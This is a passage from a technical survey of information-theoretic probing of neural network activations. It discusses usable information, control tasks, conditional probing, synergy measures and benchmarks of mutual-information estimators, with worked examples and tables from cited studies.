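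The codes in the third section show the same effect on a small scale. Taking the cube root of Z raises the usable information for linear Gaussian predictors from 0.60 to 2 bits. Giving a linear softmax probe the product AB raises its usable information about the exclusive-or from 0 to 1 bit. Neither change affects the mutual information.

The amount of usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from the other. Some functions h are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. A family of programs with realistic running times can then predict h(x) from x, but not x from h(x).

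### When usable information exceeds mutual information

Each of the two losses is an entropy plus the smallest divergence the family allows, so

$$I_V(Z\to Y) = I(Y;Z) + \text{baseline gap} - \text{approximation gap}$$

The baseline gap is the smallest divergence between the true distribution of Y and any constant prediction in V. Usable information exceeds mutual information when the baseline gap is larger than the approximation gap.

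For linear predictors with Gaussian noise of any constant variance, the baseline gap is J(Y), and the Gaussian formula gives the usable information exactly. The 3.33 bits that ridge gives for the ±1 target is therefore the correct usable information for this family. It exceeds the mutual information of 1 bit because no single Gaussian fits a two-valued variable well, which makes the loss without Z very high.

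A larger family can have less usable information. Both losses fall as V grows, but the loss without Z may fall further. Suppose we add predictors to the linear Gaussian family that place narrow peaks at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01, and choose the weight of each peak by a logistic function of z:

| Family | Loss without Z, bits | Loss with Z, bits | Usable information, bits |
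|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 2.05 | −1.28 | 3.33 |
| Linear Gaussian plus two-peak predictors | −4.32 | −5.32 | 1.00 |

The losses can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1. The new predictors reduce the loss without Z by 6.37 bits and the loss with Z by only 4.04 bits, so the usable information drops to the true value of 1 bit.

For a discrete target Y, usable information is a lower bound on mutual information if V contains a constant prediction equal to the true frequencies of Y, as it does for every softmax probe with an intercept. The loss without Z is then H(Y), and enlarging V cannot reduce it further. Usable information therefore equals mutual information minus the approximation gap, so a larger family can raise it but not lower it.

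Usable information can exceed the true information even when the target is discrete. For example, if V contains only predictors that give one side of the fair coin 80% and the other 20%, the best loss is 1.32 bits without the 90% reliable record and 0.52 bits with it. The usable information is then 0.80 bits, above the true 0.531. Adding a 50–50 predictor to V cuts the loss without the record to 1 bit and the usable information to 0.478 bits.

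### Changing the units of the target

R² is also related to a special case of usable information. If the Gaussian noise has a fixed variance of ½, the loss in nats is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information for linear predictors is then the variance of Y minus the mean squared error, which equals $R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$, or "unnormalised" R².

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) object that this measure depends on the target's units. In the first section's Gaussian example, where R² is 0.5 and Y has a variance of 2, the measure is 1 nat. Multiplying Y by a leaves R² unchanged but multiplies the variance by a², so the measure becomes a² nats. The mutual information stays at 0.35 nats. In a study of dates, switching from years to months would multiply the measure by 144.

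The objection is correct for this family. A change of units only changes the size of Y relative to the noise the family assumes. Unlike decryption, it does not make Y easier to predict from Z. The problem disappears if the noise variance is also free to vary, because the measure then becomes the Gaussian formula, which gives 0.5 bits for every nonzero a. Nonlinear changes to Y, such as cubing it, would still alter the result. Class labels have no units, so the objection does not affect softmax probes.

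To study how far ahead language models plan, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained a network to compress blocks of activations into discrete codes, then estimated the mutual information between the codes. Renaming the codes does not change this quantity. But the scale of each activation coordinate can still affect which details the codes keep, because the compression minimises squared reconstruction error.

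### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest lower bound. They reject the idea that a probe might have "just learned the task" instead of revealing what the representation encodes, because if a probe can learn to predict Y from Z on new data, Z has information about Y.

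This is the right choice if the goal is to estimate mutual information. But Pimentel and colleagues also prove that if no two sentences produce the same activations in BERT, the activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the text does, because they determine the sentence. The same is true of any layer that keeps all sentences distinct, even in a network with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language and give the same result for all these networks, which makes estimating mutual information less interesting.

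For the same reason, mutual information stays the same when a layer reversibly rearranges its input, even if the rearrangement makes a feature easier for later layers to read.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard it is to estimate that theoretical quantity accurately. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. In principle, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it must hold at least as much information about the part of speech as fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in 6 of 11 languages, by up to 0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to finite training data, which may not be enough for a probe to learn to recover the word from BERT's vector. Even with the strongest probes they could train, the estimates partly measured how easy the information was to learn. They call for a rigorous measure of this "ease of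 extraction" and mention the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible attempt.

### The argument for simple probes

Researchers who prefer simple probes worry that a powerful probe may compute the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. For part-of-speech tagging, it works as follows:

1. Assign each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random.
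2. Label every occurrence of the word with that tag, regardless of context.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random tags and measure its accuracy on separate text.
4. Subtract this from its accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no linguistic pattern, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. For the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, the results were:

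| Probe | Real tags, % | Random tags, % | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but far better at memorising random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its small advantage on real tags may come from the MLP's own power. In a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, an MLP was right 92.3% of the time and a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear one, 89.0%. They conclude that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about syntax, so they do not reject MLPs altogether. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as a check on probe capacity.

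The random tag in a control task is a fixed function of the word, so if the activations identify the word, their mutual information with the tag equals the tag's full entropy. The MLP's 92.8% accuracy is therefore evidence of information in the activations, not information created by the probe, even though nothing in ELMo's training involved these tags. A researcher who doesn't want to count such information needs a measure other than mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table. Choosing probes for selectivity therefore penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language.

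Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a control task on a language model with random weights, and accuracy fell substantially for all three probing methods it tested. In ELMo, the linear probe was slightly less accurate on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the representation is equivalent to randomising the labels as a control, so switching from one to the other would not avoid the dispute.

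Control tasks can still reveal a misleading score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained an MLP probe to predict the colours of objects from the activations of six language models. The right colour was among the probe's top ten guesses 82–88% of the time, but the control label was among them 88–99% of the time. The test inputs did not appear in the training data, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The list of common colours is probably so short that ten guesses cover most of it. Usable information already corrects for this because it is measured relative to the loss without Z, which reflects how common each label is.

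### Matching the family to a reader

The strongest available probe is the right choice for testing whether an attacker with access to the activations could recover a user's name. Even if the probe does a lot of computation, the attacker could do the same computation. If the question is what a later part of the network can use, the probe family V should resemble that part.

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) follows the second approach, using forecasting networks whose last step is a linear function of the activations. For properties of the input such as volatility, MLP probes reached their highest accuracy at the embedding, the network's first step, while linear probes improved later, at the feed-forward layer. This layer cannot have added information about the input, so it must have put existing information into a form that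 a linear forecasting step can use. A linear probe matches the reader exactly only for the activations that the forecasting step receives directly, because earlier activations pass through more nonlinear layers first.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the language model's own output matrix as the reader. The method, called the logit lens, applies this matrix to the activations of an earlier layer and requires no training. Billa used it to predict the success of steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change the model's output. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between the logit lens's best accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. A trained logistic regression was over 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect, so its accuracy predicted steering success poorly.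 Part of the logit lens's correlation comes from concepts for which both its accuracy and the steering effect were near zero. Without those concepts, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

### The gap between linear and MLP probes

Billa also reports a "probe gap", the accuracy of an MLP minus that of the logit lens. For geography prompts such as "Paris is the capital of", the MLP's best accuracy was 1.00 and the logit lens's was 0.28, a gap of 0.72. Billa interprets a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. The logistic regression results suggest that the information may instead be encoded linearly, in directions the output matrix does not use. Replacing the logit lens with a trained linear probe would help to distinguish these explanations.

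Several studies do compare trained probes, and the gaps are mostly small or negative:

- *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) gives the gap its own column in the results. For identifying the language of a text, it averaged less than one percentage point across six models.
- *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) studied how models that process audio encode features of speech beyond the words. Across 19 layers in four models, the MLP's accuracy ranged from 4.1 points below the linear probe's to 0.4 above, with a mean of 1.0 below.
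- *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinations in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. In 18 comparisons, the MLP's AUC was never more than 0.030 higher. For the model Mistral on Hinglish prompts, it was 0.699, against 0.893 for the linear probe.

In terms of the approximation ("approx") and estimation ("est") gaps of each probe, a comparison in bits measures

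$$\text{measured gap} = (\text{approx}_{\text{lin}} - \text{approx}_{\text{MLP}}) - (\text{est}_{\text{MLP}} - \text{est}_{\text{lin}})$$

A clearly negative result reflects the MLP's larger estimation gap, as in the previous section. A result near zero could mean that there is no nonlinear information or that the MLP had too few examples to learn it.

*Heard but Not Heeded* concludes that its linear accuracies are close to the ceiling for both linear and nonlinear decoding, but its MLP usually does worse than a linear probe, so it is weak evidence of a ceiling. Garg and Shani conclude that CLIP's last layer has lost spatial relations rather than encoded them nonlinearly, partly because an MLP improved the score there by only 0.020. The same MLP did poorly on word counts, which weakens that part of the argument. Repeating the comparison with half the training data would help show whether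 the gap between the MLP and the linear probe is still growing with more data and so has not reached its final value.

### Families chosen by symmetry

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proposes a way to choose V without knowing the reader. Suppose two language models give identical output scores for every input, and each computes its scores as a linear function of its final activations. Under mild conditions, one model's final activations are then an invertible affine transformation (a linear transformation plus a shift) of the other's. A probe in V for one model should have an equivalent in V for the other, so V should stay the same under every such transformation.

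They also require the family to be simple, which they define as being a finite-dimensional vector space of functions. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes are degree 1. Degree 2 adds squares and products, which are enough to compute the exclusive-or.

Affine transformations of Z do not change the usable information for such a family. Mutual information is unchanged by a much wider set of transformations, almost any of which can change the logit lens's accuracy. The symmetry requirement rules out probes restricted to a few chosen coordinates, as well as ridge with a fixed penalty, whose estimate depends on the scale of the coordinates. MLPs of a fixed size meet this requirement, because their first layer can absorb an affine transformation, and fail only the requirement of finite dimensions.

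The theorem does not specify the polynomial's degree, which can make a large difference. On a task that required combining information from different tokens, a restricted kind of quadratic probe had an AUC 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear probes in Pythia language models of several sizes. The symmetry argument applies only to the final activations. At earlier layers, the activations of two models with identical outputs need not be related by an affine transformation, so there is less reason to prefer polynomials.

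## Comparing estimates across layers, baselines and combinations

Many probing studies report that a feature grows stronger from one layer to the next, that activations add information to a simpler baseline, or that two sources carry more information together than apart. Each of these results is a difference between information estimates, and a difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound. It can be too high, too low or of the wrong sign, even when both estimates are valid.

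### The bias of a difference

Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the expected estimates for two representations. Each equals the true information minus a gap, $L_i = I_i - g_i$, where $g_i$ is the approximation gap plus the estimation gap. Subtracting gives

$$L_2 - L_1 = (I_2 - I_1) + (g_1 - g_2)$$

The bias of the difference is therefore the first gap minus the second. It is zero if the gaps are equal, and otherwise it can be positive or negative.

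Some errors cancel when two probes predict the same target on the same examples. H(Y) drops out of the difference between their estimates, so an error in estimating H(Y) doesn't affect that difference. For a continuous target, J(Y) drops out too, and the difference between two ridge estimates is $\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1-R_1^2}{1-R_2^2}$. Much of the test-set noise also cancels if the researcher subtracts the two probes' losses example by example and calculates the standard error from those differences.

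But lower bounds alone can never prove that information rose. That would require an upper bound on $I_1$ that is below $L_2$. For a discrete target, the only upper bound that always holds is H(Y), and $L_2$ cannot exceed H(Y) either.

### A rising estimate and falling information

Suppose layer 1 holds the cubic code from the third section, which carries 2 bits about a Gaussian target Y. Layer 2 undoes the cubing by taking the cube root, but also adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 8/105. The total noise around Y is then 1/15 + 8/105 = 1/7, so layer 2 carries $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+7) = 1.5$ bits about Y. Because Y and layer 2 are jointly Gaussian, a linear probe recovers all 1.5 bits.

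| | Layer 1, bits | Layer 2, bits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True information | 2.00 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| Linear estimate | 0.60 | 1.50 | +0.90 |
| Gap | 1.40 | 0 | −1.40 |

In a plot of the linear estimate by layer, the feature would seem to emerge at layer 2, although a quarter of the information has been lost there. If the layers were reversed, so that the code started out linear and was then cubed without noise, the linear estimate would fall by 1.40 bits even though the information stayed the same.

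If layer 2 receives its input only from layer 1, then by the data processing inequality layer 1 must hold at least as much information as layer 2. Layer 1 therefore holds at least 1.5 bits, although its linear estimate was only 0.60, and the linear gap must have shrunk by at least 0.9 bits between layer 1 and layer 2. In a transformer, this argument applies to the activations of the whole sequence, because a single position can gain information from other positions through attention.

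Differences in the estimation gap cause the same problem. Suppose two models hold the same information in linear form, one in 1,000 coordinates and the other in 2,000. With 5,000 training examples and Gaussian activations, the least-squares estimate is 0.16 bits too low for the first model and 0.37 bits too low for the second, so the wider model seems to hold 0.21 bits less.

### What activations add to a baseline

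Researchers often want to know what a representation Z reveals about Y beyond some baseline B, such as the identity of the current word. This is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;Z|B) = I(Y;Z,B) - I(Y;B)$$

The usual way to estimate how much information Z adds to B is to fit one probe to B and another to B and Z together, then subtract the first estimate from the second. The bias of this difference is the gap for B alone minus the gap for the pair. If the linear probe misses much of the information in B, and Z holds the same information in a form the probe can use more easily, the difference overstates what Z adds. For example, let B be the cubic code and Z its cube root. Z adds nothing, since B determines it, but the linear estimate rises from 0.60 to 2 bits, so Z appears to add 1.40 bits. The difference can also be too small. If B and Z are the two coins in the exclusive-or example,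 Z adds 1 bit but the linear difference is zero.

Like usable information, the linear difference is never negative with unlimited data, so a small positive value is weak evidence that Z adds anything.

If the baseline B is discrete and has few values, the best prediction of Y from B is a table of frequencies with one row for each value of B. With enough data, the table gives a nearly exact estimate of the entropy of Y given B. Subtracting the cross-entropy of a probe on B and Z from this estimate gives a valid lower bound on the conditional information, provided that the estimate does not exceed the true entropy.

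#### Conditional probing

An older practice, which *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) calls baselined probing, is to probe Z and B separately and subtract B's score from Z's. This penalises Z for lacking what B already provides. *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* (Hewitt) gives the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it is not the word's most common one. On a sample sentence, a baseline that looks at each word in isolation gets 75% of the tags right and the representation gets 25%, so the baselined score is −50%, even though the two together get every tag right.

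Conditional probing measures the second kind of difference:

1. Train a probe on B joined to a vector of zeros of the same size as Z.
2. Train a probe from the same family on B joined to Z.
3. Subtract the first probe's performance from the second's. In the example, the result is +25%.

With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, this estimates the conditional usable information mentioned in the last section. Hewitt and colleagues used linear softmax probes on ELMo, with its context-free word embeddings as the baseline:

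| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

All values are in bits. For part of speech, conditioning halves the drop between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02. Much of what layer 2 seemed to lose was information that the word embedding already supplied. The later layers of RoBERTa, a transformer language model, showed a similar pattern for part of speech. (With unlimited data, a conditional score cannot be lower than a baselined one, so the 0.17 for sentiment reflects limited data or imperfect training.)

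If the activations Z determine the word, then Z and B together hold as much information as Z alone, so both methods estimate the same mutual information. Their estimates differ here because a linear probe recovers the word less accurately from a deep layer than from the word's embedding.

Conditional probing does not remove the bias in the cubic example. It would still give 1.40 bits, because Z adds that much for a linear reader. Hewitt accepts this, on the view that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". Reporting the 1.40 bits as information absent from B would be a mistake.

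### Ridge differences in a forecasting benchmark

In *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) used conditional estimates to measure how much written notes add to a numerical forecast. Their artificial signal is a sine wave interrupted by flat stretches. At each of 1,279 training points, the baseline B is the last two values of the signal, Z is a 16-number embedding of a note, and Y is the next value. Correct notes describe what happens next, most incorrect ones describe the opposite, and irrelevant ones mention general properties of the signal.

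Their ridge measure is the R² with text minus the R² without it. They compared it with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which applies the Gaussian formula to several variables at once, and with nearest-neighbour and critic estimates:

| Estimator | Correct | Incorrect | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, gain in R² | 0.254 | 0.057 | 0.011 |
| CCA, nats | 0.297 | 0.053 | 0.010 |
| Nearest neighbours, nats | 0.404 | 0.009 | 0.021 |
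| MINE, nats | 0.426 | 0.125 | 0.030 |
| InfoNCE, nats | 0.504 | 0.219 | 0.111 |

Every estimator ranked correct text first. Incorrect text should come second, because a forecaster can learn to predict the opposite of what the text predicts. The linear measures also ranked nine mixtures of good and bad text well. CCA's ranking had an absolute correlation of 0.90 to 1.00 with the forecasting error of five simple models.

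However, equal gains in R² can represent different amounts of information. By the Gaussian formula, an increase from 0.10 to 0.20 is 0.08 bits, while an increase from 0.85 to 0.95 is 0.79 bits. This matters when comparing datasets, since the signal's own past gave an R² of 0.37 in the benchmark but 0.65 to 0.93 in three of the real datasets that Andrews and Mengaldo also tested. Researchers can calculate the gain in bits from the ratio of the squared errors. On the benchmark's test data, correct text reduced ridge's squared error from 0.271 to 0.146, a gain of $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(0.271/0.146)$, which is 0.45 bits or 0.31 nats.

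Even this conversion can fail here, because the target has only four values, so its entropy is at most 1.39 nats. When Andrews and Mengaldo replaced the text with the answer itself, CCA gave a conditional estimate of 4.68 nats. The nearest-neighbour estimator erred low, giving −0.86 nats for correct text when the baseline had four past values instead of two, although conditional information cannot be negative. Andrews and Mengaldo attribute such results to separate biases that do not cancel.

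They recommend comparing each estimate with the same estimator's result on shuffled text. Their own figures for the two critics show why:

| Text | MINE, original | MINE, shuffled | InfoNCE, original | InfoNCE, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Incorrect | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Irrelevant | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

InfoNCE estimates are 0.07 to 0.08 nats higher than MINE estimates in every row, but the two agree to within 0.02 nats after the shuffled values are subtracted. A shuffled value is the estimate an estimator gives when there is no information to find, so it can't show how much information the estimator misses in the original data. In the exclusive-or example, a linear estimate misses all the information and is zero both before and after shuffling.

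On the seven real datasets, most estimators showed that text added information beyond that in the signal's past. But replacing each text with one from the same subject and a different date usually made no detectable difference. Comparing only with the text-free baseline would not have shown that the text was informative about its subject but not its date.

### Linear removal and nonlinear reading

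A researcher can also try to remove the baseline from the activations and probe what is left, instead of adding the baseline to the probe's input. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (Steier, 2026) did this for networks that predict the properties of molecules, to separate geometry (how the atoms are arranged) from composition (which atoms a molecule contains).

Steier described composition by six numbers, the fractions of five elements and the standardised atom count, then used least squares to predict each activation coordinate from them and kept the residuals as the new representation. As a check, Steier probed the residuals for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression gave an R² of about −0.003, while gradient-boosted trees, a nonlinear method that adds up many small decision trees, gave 0.68 to 0.95.

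| Model | Ridge R² | Boosted trees R² |
|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, small dataset | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with composition, but not necessarily independent of it. Suppose composition is a single standard Gaussian number c, and the activations are c² and c³. Regressing them on c leaves the residuals $r_1 = c^2 - 1$ and $r_2 = c^3 - 3c$. Neither is correlated with c, so a linear probe cannot predict c from them. But $r_2 = c(c^2-3) = c(r_1 - 2)$, so dividing $r_2$ by $r_1 - 2$ recovers c exactly.

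The ridge result was certain in advance. The average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, so the residuals are uncorrelated with it in the training data, whatever the model encodes. Ridge therefore predicts the training mean for every molecule, which gives an R² of about −0.003 with 2,000 molecules in five folds. The score confirms that the linear removal worked, but it is not evidence that all information about composition is gone.

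Steier calls the trees' scores inflated and recommends linear probes for residuals. The scores correctly measure what the residuals contain, though they would be misleading as measures of geometry. Ridge does not fully solve this problem, because a target that depends nonlinearly on composition can still correlate with the nonlinear traces left in the residuals. Steier acknowledges that the method counts these traces as geometry.

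They probably affect one of the paper's own conclusions. For the HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference between a molecule's electron orbitals, ridge on ANI-2x's residuals gave an R² of 0.331 and an MLP gave 0.784. Steier interprets the difference as geometric information in nonlinear form. But composition explains 39% of the variance of this target by linear regression alone, so a signal independent of composition could explain at most 61%. Some of the MLP's 78% must therefore come from composition. (The MLP figure also comes from an earlier version of the removal, in which ridge scored 0.276.)

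One way to avoid the mismatch is to use the same nonlinear family for both terms of a conditional probe. Trees given composition alone would already predict the average atomic mass almost perfectly, so the activations would add almost nothing. Another way is to hold the baseline fixed, which Steier also did by comparing isomers, molecules with the same formula but different structures, and asking which of two had the larger HOMO-LUMO gap. A logistic regression on the residuals was right for 66.5% to 94.6% of pairs, depending on the model, against 52.5% using the composition part. Composition cannot explain the residuals' accuracy, since it is the same for both molecules in a pair.

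### Synergy

Two sources can carry information together that neither carries alone, which is called synergy. A simple measure subtracts two estimates from a third:

$$I(Y;A,B) - I(Y;A) - I(Y;B)$$

This difference equals synergy minus redundancy, where redundancy is the information that either source would provide on its own. For the exclusive-or of two fair coins, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it synergy. Any estimator that uses only covariances gives zero, because the two coins and their exclusive-or have the same covariance matrix as three independent coins.

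Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, derive formulas for synergy between any number of Gaussian sources. For two sources, the method works like this:

1. Replace each source by a copy that has the same relationship with the target, and make the copies independent of each other once the target is known.
2. Calculate the uncertainty about the target given the copies.
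3. Subtract the uncertainty given the real sources. The difference is the synergy.

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, both uncertainties depend only on covariances, and the formulas recover synergy that comes from cancelling noise. In a five-source test system, two of the sources are T + U and T − U, each with a little extra noise. T is the target, with a standard deviation of 1, and U is a disturbance with a standard deviation of 2. Each of these two sources alone gives 0.16 bits about T, but adding them removes U and gives 4.8 bits. The method assigns 4.5 bits (3.14 nats) of this to synergy. With 1,000 samples, the average estimates for the full system were within 0.003 nats of the exact values.

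The same three steps give the correct 1 bit for the exclusive-or when they use the true probabilities, because the real coins determine the target and the copies carry no information about it. The Gaussian version gives zero because the covariances do not reflect the relationship.

Lyu and colleagues suggest extending the method to other data by first making each variable Gaussian, but this would not help with codes of this kind. Let A, B and C be independent standard Gaussians, and let Y have the magnitude of C and the sign of AB. A, B and Y are each already Gaussian and are pairwise independent, yet A and B together determine the sign of Y and so carry 1 bit of information about it.

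A linear estimate can also be positive, indicating synergy, where there is only redundancy. Take W from the cubic example and let the sources be W³ and W³ + W. Each source determines W and so holds the same 2 bits about Y, so the true value of the simple measure is 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 bits. A linear probe recovers 0.60 bits from the first source and 0.81 from the second. Given both, it can subtract the first from the second to get W, and so recovers all 2 bits. The linear estimate of the measure is therefore 2 − 0.60 − 0.81 = +0.59 bits.

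Even with exact Gaussian covariances, the amount of synergy depends on how synergy is defined. When the target was the sum of two independent sources plus noise, the method of Lyu and colleagues gave 0.20 nats of synergy, while three earlier methods each gave 0.34.

### When both estimators agree in sign

The true information may fall from one layer to the next even when both the linear and the MLP estimates rise, because the gap between each estimate and the true value may shrink. In the two-layer example, an MLP trained on limited data might recover 1.2 of the 2 bits at layer 1 and 1.4 of the 1.5 bits at layer 2. Its estimate would then rise by 0.2 bits and the linear estimate by 0.9, while the true information fell by 0.5.

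If both probes report a change in the wrong direction, the gap between each probe's estimate and the true information must have changed by more than the estimate did. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the changes are large and the two probes are likely to fail for different reasons. A linear probe's gap often comes from how the information is encoded, and an MLP's from a shortage of data. If refitting the MLP on half the examples barely changes its estimates at either layer, a shortage of data is a less likely explanation for the rise. Some causes affect both probes, though. A penalised regression and a briefly trained MLP can both have difficulty recovering information encoded in a low-variance direction, and both estimates would rise if the next layer scaled that direction up.

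A claim about usable information is easier to support than one about total information. If both held-out estimates rise by more than their sampling error, both trained probes predict the target better from the later layer, whether or not the total information rose. If the linear estimate rises and the MLP estimate falls, as would happen in the two-layer example with enough data, a likely explanation is that the layer lost some information and put the rest in a form that a linear probe can use.

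## Checking estimators on systems whose information is known

Researchers cannot measure how far a probe's estimate falls below the true mutual information in real activations, because the true value is unknown. In an artificial system where it is known, they can subtract the estimate from it. The protein-model audit described earlier used one such system, with a linear Gaussian signal. Other systems use codes that are harder for a linear probe to decode, and in some of them the linear estimate exceeds the true value.

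### Gaussian systems and an estimate above the truth

If Y and Z are jointly Gaussian vectors, their mutual information follows from the covariance matrix. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) sums the Gaussian formula over pairs of directions, one in each vector, with correlations $\rho_i$:

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1-\rho_i^2)\ \text{nats}$$

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built two kinds of Gaussian system for a benchmark of estimators. In the "sparse" kind, only two coordinates of Y are related to Z, each with a correlation of 0.8 to one coordinate of Z, so the mutual information is $-\ln(1-0.64)$, or 1.02 nats, however many noise coordinates surround them. In the "dense" kind, every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.5. The team published results for both in a successor benchmark, *On the Properties and Estimation of Pointwise Mutual Information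 Profiles* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023). These are averages in nats over ten datasets of 5,000 pairs, where both vectors have the stated number of coordinates:

| System | Truth | CCA | MINE | CCA minus truth | $d_Yd_Z/2n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 coordinates, dense | 1.62 | 1.87 | 1.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 coordinates, dense | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 25 coordinates, sparse | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
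| 5 coordinates, dense | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 5 coordinates, sparse | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The linear estimate is above the true value in every row. Czyż and colleagues attribute the excess to overfitting. J(Y) cannot be the cause, because the data are Gaussian. The size of the excess can be predicted. Suppose Y and Z are unrelated, with $d_Y$ and $d_Z$ coordinates.

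1. In a sample of n pairs, the correlation between one coordinate of Y and one of Z has an expected square of about 1/n, purely by chance.
2. There are $d_Yd_Z$ such pairs of coordinates, so the squared canonical correlations add up to about $d_Yd_Z/n$.
3. For small ρ, $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2)$ is about $\rho^2/2$, so the estimate is about $d_Yd_Z/2n$ nats when the truth is zero.

For Gaussian data, the excess is about the same whatever the true correlations are. The last column of the table gives the predicted excess, which matches the observed excess to within 0.01 nats.

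This error comes from scoring a fit on its own training data. The team describes a split into training and test halves for the neural estimators but not for CCA. On fresh pairs, the same fit would lose about as much as it gained here, so CCA would give roughly 1.37 nats in the first row, below MINE, and 0.96 in the third, still well above MINE. The half a bit that least squares gave on noise earlier is the same effect for a single target ($d_Y = 1$).

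### The same information in a different code

Applying a reversible map to Z, such as the cubing in the earlier example, changes how Z encodes Y but not how much information Z holds about Y. Czyż and colleagues prove this for every continuous map that keeps distinct points distinct, including maps into a space with more dimensions. They made many of their 40 test systems by applying such maps to Gaussians. The maps stretch the tails, make each coordinate uniformly distributed, or roll a line into a spiral.

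One of the maps makes it easy to vary the amount of nonlinearity. X is a two-dimensional standard Gaussian whose first coordinate has a correlation of 0.8 with Y. Z is X with each point rotated about the origin by an angle of v times its squared distance from the origin. The outer points turn further than the inner ones, which winds the direction that predicts Y into a spiral. The mutual information between Y and Z is 0.74 bits for every v. Z also has exactly the same Gaussian distribution as X, so no histogram of Y or Z alone could reveal the change.

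We can calculate what a linear probe would find with unlimited data. The squared distance has an exponential distribution with mean 2, and averaging the rotation over it gives

$$R^2 = \frac{0.64}{(1+4v^2)^2}$$

| Speed v | Linear R² | Linear estimate, bits | True information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.74 |

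Both variables are Gaussian, so every linear estimate in the table is a valid lower bound. In the team's own simulations with 10,000 pairs, the other estimators also got worse as v increased, but CCA worsened most. On a three-dimensional spiral system with a true value of 1.02 nats, CCA gave 0.24, MINE 0.43 and the nearest-neighbour estimator of Kraskov and colleagues 0.65. The nearest-neighbour estimate, which is nonlinear, was much closer than CCA's linear one but still missed about a third of the information.

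CCA did very well on Gaussians slightly distorted by a map, and it needed few samples. A benchmark of mild distortions would make linear estimates look more reliable than they are.

### Mixtures

Reversible maps can produce only some of the possible codes. The pointwise mutual information of a pair, $\ln\frac{p(y,z)}{p(y)p(z)}$, measures how much more often the two values occur together than they would by chance. Its average is the mutual information. Czyż and colleagues prove that a reversible map preserves the whole distribution of this quantity, not just its average. So no reversible map can turn a Gaussian system into one like Painsky and Tishby's example, where half the examples reveal Y almost exactly and the other half reveal nothing about it.

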